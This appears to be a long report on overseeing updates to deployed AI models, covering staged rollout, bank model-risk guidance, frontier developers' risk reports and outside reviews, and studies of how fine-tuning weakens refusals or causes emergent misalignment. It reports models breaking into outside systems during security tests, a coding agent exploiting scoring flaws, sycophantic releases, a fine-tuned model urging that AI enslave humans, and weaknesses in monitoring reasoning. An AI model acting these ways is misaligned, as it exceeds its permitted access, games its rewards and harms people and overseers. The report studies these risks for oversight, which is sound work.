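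An operator could also keep both versions and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs that an update had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In one example, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and the new one named the howler monkey. The new model's confidence predicted these errors best on multiple-choice questions. Comparing the two models' probabilities improved the prediction more often on harder mathematics and on code, but no sign worked for every task and update. The method requires access to the models' internal numbers, so it suits open models better than hosted ones.

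### Urgent fixes and staged rollout

A deployer that keeps an old version also keeps its faults. If a provider fixes a security hole only in its next snapshot, every customer pinned to the old one stays exposed until that customer finishes testing. The deployer of a downloaded model has to find and install such fixes itself. An unchanged model can also lose accuracy as the world changes. A sensible pinning policy therefore includes a date for reconsidering the version and a shorter set of tests for urgent fixes.

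Defenders of pinning reply that a deployer can bring in a new version gradually. It can first run the new version in shadow, recording its answers to real requests without acting on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk clinical uses because it puts no patient at risk. The deployer then sends the new version a small share of real traffic (a canary release) and increases that share if the results remain good. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that went through these steps region by region, while its operators kept the previous system ready in case they had to roll back to it.

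*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the digital bank Nubank starts new versions of its customer-service agents on 1% to 5% of traffic and runs its full tests before changing the underlying model. When Nubank moved one agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model stopped looking up customers' details before answering, because nobody had explicitly told it to. Adding one instruction fixed this, and the GPT-5 version then did better on nearly every check, although its answers were longer. An automatic switch would have exposed customers to the fault before Nubank had tested the new model.

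A small canary release limits harm but also makes rare harms harder to notice. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong and a service handles a million a day, a 1% release exposes about one person a day instead of 100, but it also gives the operator only about one case a day from which to spot the problem. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that comparisons are also unreliable when the data are drifting. A new version tested this week may receive different requests from those the old one received last week, so it helps to run both versions over the same days on randomly divided traffic.

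In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a staged upgrade process on a simulated robot arm over six rounds. Immediate replacement had a slightly higher success rate than the staged process (72.9% against 67.4%), but by the last round 60% of its activations were unsafe, while the staged process had none. Shadow running exposed the 40% of regressions that tests in an isolated environment had missed. When a new version went wrong after activation, rollback worked in 79.8% of cases.

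A successful rollback restores the software, but it can't recall a payment or an email that an agent has already sent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends shadow running or human approval, rather than a live trial, for agents that can alter records. It also says that every live trial needs a stopping rule fixed in advance and someone with the authority to apply it.

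### Retired snapshots

Rollback on a hosted service also depends on the provider still offering the old version. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how open-source projects moved off models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. Of these late moves, 45% looked like planned changes and 40% like repairs, so not all of the projects had broken. Some failures went unnoticed, including an app for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

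Few of these developers seem to have tested the replacement as this view requires. Only 4.5% of their descriptions of the change mentioned a test suite. Fine-tuned applications needed a median of 693 added lines of code, compared with six for applications that used only a prompt.

Longer notice seems to help projects move on time. Projects moved late in 89% of cases after Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, but in only 13% after OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. Kim estimates that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late move by roughly 60% to 65%. That estimate is based on 13 retirements, and moving off the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have prompted people to plan. Kim argues that providers would lose few customers by giving longer notice, because only 8% of the projects switched to another provider. But by the same figure, providers also seem to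 lose few customers by giving short notice, so deployers that want longer support may have to secure it in their contracts.

### Firms without a test set

A small firm may have no collection of graded cases to test against. Gupta and colleagues say that a few hundred good yes-or-no labels are enough for a useful test. If three people each labeled 300 cases at two minutes a case, the work would take 30 hours in total. A random 300 of the insurer's 1,000 cases would include about nine of the 30 regressions, seven or eight of them storm claims, which should be enough to reveal the problem. A random sample would probably miss rarer harms, such as diet advice to someone with an eating disorder, so someone has to write test cases for those.

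Automated grading can reduce the work if the firm knows how often the grader is wrong. Verint, a business software company, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, first compared automated graders with human judgements of about 120 answers. On Verint's own questions, the best grader passed 90.5% of the correct answers and 37.5% of the incorrect ones. If *c* is the true share of correct answers, then

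pass rate = 0.905*c* + 0.375(1 − *c*)

so a five-point fall in the pass rate would mean a fall of about nine points in correctness.

Verint chose Qwen3-32B, an open model, for most of the service. Casey and colleagues estimated that it was 9.8 points more accurate than the old model on Verint's own questions, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2. Small test sets can therefore support a decision when the difference is large. But this comparison used averages, so it could have missed regressions like those in the insurer's storm claims.

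### Version control in aviation

Aviation regulators also want close control over versions. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, said that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. It lists configuration control as part of the evidence that a system is safe. Configuration control means knowing exactly which version of each component is in use and managing every change. The paper does not bar systems that learn in use, but a model whose weights changed during operation would have difficulty meeting that requirement. EASA published its detailed specifications for trustworthy AI as a proposal in November 2025.

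EASA would also match the amount of evidence it requires to how much people rely on the system. An AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently checks all its output. On the same principle, a law firm whose lawyers check every draft could accept a new version after a short test, while a hospital whose alarms go straight to nurses would need a much longer test.

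## The case for supervising the organisation instead of each version

Repeated review and pinning require someone to examine each new version, and approval in advance requires someone to predict what it will contain. Both tasks get harder as updates become more frequent. If Cursor released a new Composer every five hours, no outside reviewer could keep pace. A fourth view is that a supervisor should examine the organisation that makes the changes. The supervisor would ask who may alter a model, which tests an update has to pass, who can stop a release, and how the organisation would notice harm afterwards. If those arrangements work, the organisation's own staff can handle most individual versions.

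A supervisor who checks a random sample of a company's model changes is much more likely to discover that the company repeatedly skips its tests than to find a single harmful version. Suppose a bank changed its models 250 times last year, and its supervisor picks 20 of the changes at random and reads the records. If the bank skipped its own tests on 25 of the 250, the supervisor has an 89% chance of picking at least one of those. If the bank did every test and one version was harmful anyway, the chance of picking that version is only 8%.

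### Abilities that appear after release

Goemans and colleagues give another reason to look beyond the model. A review before release works only if the developer can find out in advance what people will be able to do with the model. This was easier when a model's abilities depended mainly on the data and compute used to train it. Goemans and colleagues argue that a growing share of those abilities now comes from improvements made elsewhere, which they call "non-model gains".

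Some new abilities come from giving a model more computing time for each answer. With one such technique, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Other abilities come from tools or from fine-tuning for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent built on a language model to find a previously unknown security flaw. Restricted material, such as classified data, can also add abilities that the developer cannot test. A reviewer who tested only the bare model would miss all of these abilities.

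Goemans and colleagues therefore want to add "entity governance", which means oversight of the organisations that develop and deploy AI. It covers reporting channels, safety committees and rules about who is responsible for what, and in stricter forms a company might need authorisation to operate. A company could, for example, require an extra review whenever it gives a released model more time to reason, even though this doesn't change the model's weights.

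The paper supports continuing to review models. The underlying model still limits what tools and extra computing time can achieve, and many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. The paper also lists weaknesses in its proposal. The oversight would be hard to apply to people who modify downloaded open models, licensing may protect established companies from competitors, and compliance can turn into box-ticking. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which such oversight would cover.

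### Bank models under SR 26-2

US bank supervisors have worked in roughly this way since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Banks review their own models, and supervisors look at how well they do it. The guidance has no step at which a supervisor approves a model.

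The amount of review depends on a model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the model) with purpose (what the bank uses it for). A model that predicts loan defaults may be immaterial while the bank is trying it out on a few hundred loans. The bank can then just list it and watch for changes that would make it more material. If the bank starts using the same model for every mortgage, it should review the model much more rigorously, even though nobody has retrained it.

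Review also has to include "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people who have not simply adopted the developers' view. They need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing to get them fixed. The last condition is easy to neglect. OpenAI, for example, released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users despite some expert testers' unease.

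SR 26-2 sets no timetable for validation, the bank's check that a model performs as expected. The timing depends on factors such as how often and how much the model changes. A bank could run automatic tests on a fraud model after each weekly retraining and have independent staff examine the whole retraining process twice a year. It could fully validate every version of a mortgage model that it retrains once a year. This flexibility fits the evidence that some models deteriorate within months and others hardly deteriorate in a decade. It also lets a bank put its budget ahead of its customers when it chooses a schedule.

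Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank may use a model earlier if it has an urgent need. The bank should then tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. A bank facing a new kind of card fraud could release a retrained detector on Monday, let it flag payments for staff without blocking them, and finish validation by Friday. An operator fixing a security hole could do much the same.

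Banks should also consider how their models affect one another. A supervisor who examined a whole hospital this way could ask about combinations like the one in CERRE's surgery case.

The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. The vendor may keep its code and data secret, so the bank has to learn what it can about the design and keep comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes. If the bank customises the model, it should document and evaluate its changes. The vendor can still replace the model between checks.

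SR 26-2 is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not itself enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it. The agencies can act only if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. The OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a final rule on such practices in August, as part of an effort to focus supervision on the most significant risks. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for criticising banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

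### The gap for generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's model for predicting loan defaults but not the generative chatbot that explains the loan to customers, although the chatbot probably changes more often. Banks should still decide on suitable controls for the excluded tools, and an opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, points out that the rules on what banks do with a model's output have not changed.

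In April the agencies promised to ask banks and others for information about generative AI "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The request was still planned in July, according to the consultancy CRA (2026), and seems not to have appeared by the end of November. CRA also found that countries' approaches to model and AI risk were diverging, which makes it harder for an international bank to run one process everywhere.

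Examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, without waiting for new guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The same month, state attorneys general urged Congress to act on the threat AI poses to the financial system.

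On November 4 the OCC gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. It suggests ranking uses by what could go wrong and how much people have delegated to the system, rather than by technical sophistication (OCC, 2026). A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that helps staff draft memos.

The framework deals with changing models more directly than SR 26-2 does. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess a use after a material change. It may also adjust how often and how independently it validates a model, based on how fast the model changes and whether a supplier updates it continuously. These steps are optional, because the framework creates no requirements for banks. An examiner can ask a bank how it would notice that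 its supplier had changed a model, but a bank without a good answer has not broken any rule in the framework.

### What makes frontier developers reassess a model

The developers of the most capable models have written rules of this kind for themselves. Each company's safety framework states which dangerous abilities the company will test for and how it will respond if a model has them. Early versions tied the tests to changes in the model. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that also counts better training methods, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

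Those time limits mattered because a long series of small updates might never set off a compute trigger. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 instead covered every frontier model that the company planned to release, along with smaller updates that brought an unexpectedly large rise in capability. Like other triggers based on behaviour, the rule for smaller updates works only if the company tests each one.

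Anthropic now also publishes risk reports that describe its models as of a given date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August covered its models as of July 15, and the previous report was dated February 24. The August report included Model 2, an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. If reviews began only when a model was about to go on sale, there would have been no reason to examine Model 2, even though it could cause harm inside the company.

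A report tied to a fixed date is also soon outdated. The August report did not cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after July 15. A developer can try to address this by writing a risk assessment that also covers later models. Anthropic tried this in a 2025 pilot, arguing that the low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 extended to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This approach has the same weakness as an approved change plan, because the developer has to foresee how later models will differ.

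METR, a group that evaluates AI systems and their risks, has also tried reviewing several companies over a single period. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. This approach can include any model a company is running, whether or not the company has released it.

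What happens after a bad finding is less certain. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a rule turns out to be badly designed, but a periodic report protects people only if someone will act on it.

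### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's reviews show how much an outsider can learn from a company's own account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August report's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence could still support "very low". In October, the reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low.

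They reached this view mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If good safeguards had kept the risk low, the conclusion might have carried over to the next model under the same safeguards. A conclusion based on limited ability can't be assumed to carry over, because developers train new models largely to make them more capable. It has to be checked again whenever ability rises, which means returning to the review of individual models.

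Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did. A customer who read only the public report would have thought too highly of the company's controls.

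This was a fairly light review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

In May, METR (2026) found that the "Risks from automated R&D" section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A threshold is a weak trigger if the company and a well-informed outsider can disagree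 about whether a model has passed it.

In September Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so they could examine training processes as well as finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. According to a Japanese report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026), in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and it could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

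Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banking, arguing that METR has too few people, its staff have close social ties to the companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The last point seems the most serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after an unwelcome finding. But even an evaluator that cannot block a release can tell the public what it has found, as METR did in October, and most customers could not learn as much by themselves.

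### Looking for harm after release

If nobody approves each version, much of the protection has to come from noticing harm quickly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already treats this as a duty for developers. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers retest released models whenever someone discovers a new way to get more capability out of them, and watch public rankings and code-sharing sites for these discoveries. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may look for rare events that could cause serious harm as well as track average performance.

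Frequent updates make rare harms harder to find. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, an operator has to check about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A bank with 2,000 conversations a day would need 15 days to collect that many. If it changed the model every week, it would replace each version before it had enough conversations to judge it. It could combine the records of several versions, but then it might not know which update had caused the problem.

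Good records can reveal a problem months later. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. These revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Nobody could have found the fourth incident by testing the models on sale in August.

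Periodic reports can also reveal faults in how a company trains its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several that Anthropic disclosed in August. The company had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. Such grading can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. A fault in the training process can affect every later model trained the same way, so finding it may do more good than testing any single version.

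### Good procedures and bad versions

A company can follow sound procedures and still release a harmful version, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. The bank agencies accept in SR 26-2 that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. How much this matters depends partly on the pace of change. If a company makes *N* updates a year, a share *h* of them would be harmful, and its tests catch a share *c* of the harmful ones, then

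harmful releases per year = *N* · *h* · (1 − *c*)

Suppose 2% of updates are harmful and tests catch 95% of those. A company that updates monthly would release a harmful version about once in 83 years. A company that updates every five hours, or 1,752 times a year, would release almost two a year. To match the slower company's record, its tests would have to catch about 99.97% of harmful updates. Small updates are probably harmful less often than large ones, so the real gap may be narrower. Still, a supervisor who holds both companies to the same testing standard accepts far more harm from the faster one.

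A developer can know about a fault in its models and still fail to prevent the damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the security incidents partly on the company's own operational failures and partly on two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's procedures had already identified both tendencies, and the company had described them in documents published with earlier models. The models still broke into real systems when a testing partner's setup mistakenly gave them internet access.

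Supporters can answer that reviewing every version would also miss some harms, and that a supervisor who knows the company can make it fix the process that let them through. This is a good answer for harms that people notice and can reverse, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. It is much weaker for a hospital dosing system, where the first bad version may kill someone before anyone corrects the process. A supervisor could sensibly leave routine updates to a well-run organisation and still insist on a separate test of each version that makes irreversible decisions. This fits the OCC's principle that more serious uses may need more independent validation.

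## Can a small amount of training have a large effect?

Most proposals for reviewing changed models let small updates through with little or no testing, and the easiest way to measure an update's size is by the amount of training. If harm grew steadily with that amount, a regulator could set a limit, as the European Commission did with its one-third rule, and operators could release anything below it after a routine check. But if a few thousand examples can change how a model behaves on subjects the examples never mention, such a limit exempts updates that need testing.

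### Harmless data and weaker refusals

By 2023, developers were training models to refuse dangerous requests, and other companies were fine-tuning those models for their own work. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether the refusals survived. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular public datasets meant only to make models more useful. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 score the answers. Both models had become more willing to help with harmful requests, though the increase was smaller than after training on deliberately harmful data.

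Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations. The model may forget part of its safety training as it learns something new, or training only on helpful answers may upset the balance between helpfulness and caution. They imagined a company that fine-tunes a chatbot for high-school students and relies on the original developer's safety work without checking whether it still works.

Those models are now old, but a recent experiment found a similar effect and measured it more carefully. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples: 600 instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. They registered their main predictions in advance and repeated the training three times with different random starting points. An automatic classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to 291 harmful requests before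 training and 17.9% afterwards. The researchers detected no change in English.

When Nikkumbh and colleagues trained on only the English and Chinese examples, the classifier again flagged about 18% of Korean answers, so the Korean examples were not the cause. A reviewer who read this training data would have had no reason to worry about Korean.

The classifier overestimated the rise in harmful answers. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team rated the answers without knowing which version had written each one. They all found a rise, but of only six to ten percentage points, about 40% to 75% of the classifier's estimate. That is still a substantial change for so little training, and a business serving Korean customers would want to know about it.

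### Emergent misalignment

Weaker refusals matter mainly when someone asks for something dangerous. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, Nature, January 2026) describes a change that also affects people who ask innocent questions.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole the answer didn't mention. On new requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the training intended, while the original model rarely did. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a killer to someone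 who was tired of their husband. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They had selected the questions, so the 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would behave badly in ordinary use.

Comparisons with other models narrow down the cause. Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the problem. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned either when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model generalises from the intent that the answers seem to show, which looks malicious when a security hole is added to someone's program without telling them but not when it is supplied for a lesson.

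In the last comparison, models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models mostly kept refusing explicit harmful requests while giving malicious answers to innocent ones. A reviewer who checked only refusals would probably have approved them.

Betley and colleagues concluded that stopping training early is not a simple way to let a model learn its task without the wider damage. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on secure or insecure code and tested both versions every ten steps. The two versions began to differ first in the code they wrote and then, after about 40 steps, in misalignment. The insecure version was still getting better at its task long after that.

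### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine only, or about everything. In principle, both fit the data equally well, since every example is about medicine. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models tend to learn to give bad advice about everything.

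As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to that list, and adding it can make a behaviour more or less likely. Soligo and colleagues found one direction for general misalignment and another for narrow misalignment. The general one achieved a lower loss, held up better when they disturbed it, and had more influence when the model processed the kind of text that models first learn from. Since training moves a model towards lower loss, the model tends to end up with the general version. An intuitive explanation might be that the narrow version requires the model to learn both the bad behaviour and a rule about when to apply it.

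A developer can still train the model to learn the narrow version by adding a KL penalty, the same kind of term that Usama and Qadir used to limit leakage, but the developer has to know that the penalty is needed. Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict emergent misalignment, and a provider writing a change control plan would probably have missed it too.

They also found that models trained on different bad datasets developed much the same misalignment direction. If that were always true, an auditor could look for the direction in any updated model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They compared directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In one model, the directions learned from bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure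 code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. An auditor who relied on a single known direction could therefore miss the problem, or make it worse while trying to fix it.

Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads most to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured resemblance by the distance between activations in the original model, before any harmful training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the data and how harmful the model's answer was after training averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the prompts perfectly. Individual prompts are harder to predict than this suggests, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best. The method shows where harm from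 a bad dataset is likely to appear, but not whether a given dataset is bad.

Misalignment depends on form as well as subject. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues had similarly found that asking for answers as Python code brought out misalignment in models that had seemed fine in ordinary conversation. An operator that fine-tunes a model on code should therefore test its behaviour in code as well as in chat.

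### From deliberately bad data to business data

Few companies would knowingly train a model on 6,000 insecure programs. The secure-code comparison suggests that training on competently written code does not cause emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues also cite a follow-up study in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. A software firm's archive with the usual share of mistakes would be far below that threshold.

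There are other reasons for caution in applying the result to business. Most of the datasets in this research were produced at least partly by other language models. One study that used incorrect answers written by people did find broad misalignment, but it also found incoherent answers, which an operator would be more likely to notice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the effect considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the answers were similar in length, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Betley and colleagues say that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

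Emergent misalignment would most plausibly reach ordinary products through training that accidentally rewards cheating. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on examples of models exploiting flaws in their scoring also led to emergent misalignment. Cursor's Composer found two such flaws while learning from live users. Its cheating was much milder and may have had no effect beyond programming, but it shows how a company can reward bad behaviour without deliberately putting any in its training data. Emergent misalignment is therefore a good reason to check what an update teaches a model, but it is weak evidence that a typical customer-service or medical fine-tune will turn a model malicious.

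### Medical, legal and financial models

For ordinary updates, studies of models adapted to a profession are a better guide, and their results vary widely. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant built by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions about making illegal drugs. Its score on a medical exam barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a hospital that tested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

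*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 published medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Seven of the 14 medical models broke medical ethics less often than their counterparts. The average difference was 3.4 points in the medical models' favour, but chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.451).

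That average hides consistent differences between developers. The UltraMedical models were safer than the Llama models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe in its small version but safer in its large one. The comparison probably understates the damage fine-tuning can do, because many of these models were based on Llama models, which already violated medical ethics on about 80% of the instructions on average, leaving few refusals for fine-tuning to remove.

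The changes were smaller when Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three models with 1 to 2.6 billion weights, each on 9,502 medical, 15,000 legal or 15,000 financial examples. One model refused no harmful requests even before this training. For the other two, the share of 200 harmful requests they did not refuse rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but by only 3.3 percentage points on average. On a truthfulness test based on common falsehoods, Google's Gemma-2 2B lost six to seven points after medical or financial training, whereas Llama 3.2 1B gained about two after legal or financial training.

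*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) reports larger losses. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 33% to 38% of the prompts in three safety tests. Fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics had almost the same effect. The medical questions came from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams. Paramkusham also used MedQA, but in that study the training raised Llama 3.2 1B's failures to refuse only from 8.5% to 13.3%. The two studies used different models, training settings and safety tests, so it is hard to say which of these caused the difference. But a regulator told only that a model was "fine-tuned on medical exam questions" could not have worked out the size of the loss.

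### Training that preserves refusals

A developer can reduce the damage by changing how it trains. Asif and Amiri first identify the patterns of activation that lead the original model to refuse. They then penalise any training that disturbs them:

total loss = task loss + λ · (change along the refusal patterns)²

Suppose training would shift the activations by 3 units along the refusal patterns and by 4 units in unrelated directions. The penalty is λ × 3² = 9λ, where λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the task. The 4-unit shift adds nothing to the penalty, so the model can still use those directions to learn its task.

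With this method, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 3.5% to 5.5% of the test prompts after medical, general or mathematical training, instead of 33% to 40%. Accuracy on the new task was about two points lower than with ordinary training. Gemma-2-2B lost 3.7 points on mathematics. Losses of this size can matter because fine-tuning often improves accuracy only slightly. Usama and Qadir's ordinary medical training, for example, raised it by only 2.8 points. Asif and Amiri varied λ in a harsher stress test. A moderate setting cut harmful answers from 41% to 12% and lowered task performance by about one point. Cutting them to 7%, the original model's level, lowered performance by about three points.

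Adding refusals to the training data can also limit the rise in harmful answers. Nikkumbh and colleagues mixed five copies each of 47 of Tiny Aya's own refusals into the harmless training data. Flagged Korean answers rose less than with SafeGrad, a method that adjusts training steps when they conflict with the model's refusals. SafeGrad still held the rise to 4.4 points instead of 12.7, with almost no further loss on the task. Mixing in refusals made the model refuse more harmless requests, which could annoy a shop's customers but might be acceptable on a crisis line.

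The wrong examples can weaken refusals further. Paramkusham tried three ways of preserving safety, and none reduced harmful compliance in the two models that had refusal behavior to preserve. One method mixed in answers from a collection of conversations that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. It increased failures to refuse by another 9.6 points on average, probably because most of those answers were simply helpful ones. Results also varied widely between runs. For Gemma-2 2B trained on finance, three runs that differed only in their random starting point failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of harmful requests.

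Some methods repair a model's safety after fine-tuning. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add the original model's refusal direction back into the weights of five public models fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The largest improvement was in a financial version of Gemma-2 9B, whose rate of answering harmful financial requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0%. Its score also fell by 1.3 points on financial questions and by five points on a general reading test, and its rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests rose by 1.3 points. A financial version of Llama 2 barely improved, from 8.5% to 7.1%. The method needs the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model, so a customer of a hosted service cannot use it.

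A repair is also a change to the model, so it needs its own test. For the clinical assistant in *SafeTune*, one repair took about three seconds, raised the refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0%, and lowered the medical score by 0.6 points. The same kind of repair at full strength ruined the model, leaving it with a refusal rate of 13.5% and a medical score of 20.7%.

### Compute and better predictors

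The number of training examples says little about the size of these effects:

| Model and training data | Examples | What the researchers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, legal (Paramkusham) | 15,000 | Harmful requests not refused | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, medical (Paramkusham) | 9,502 | Harmful requests not refused | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, consultations (*SafeTune*) | 8,000 | Harmful requests not refused | 13.0% | 42.5% |
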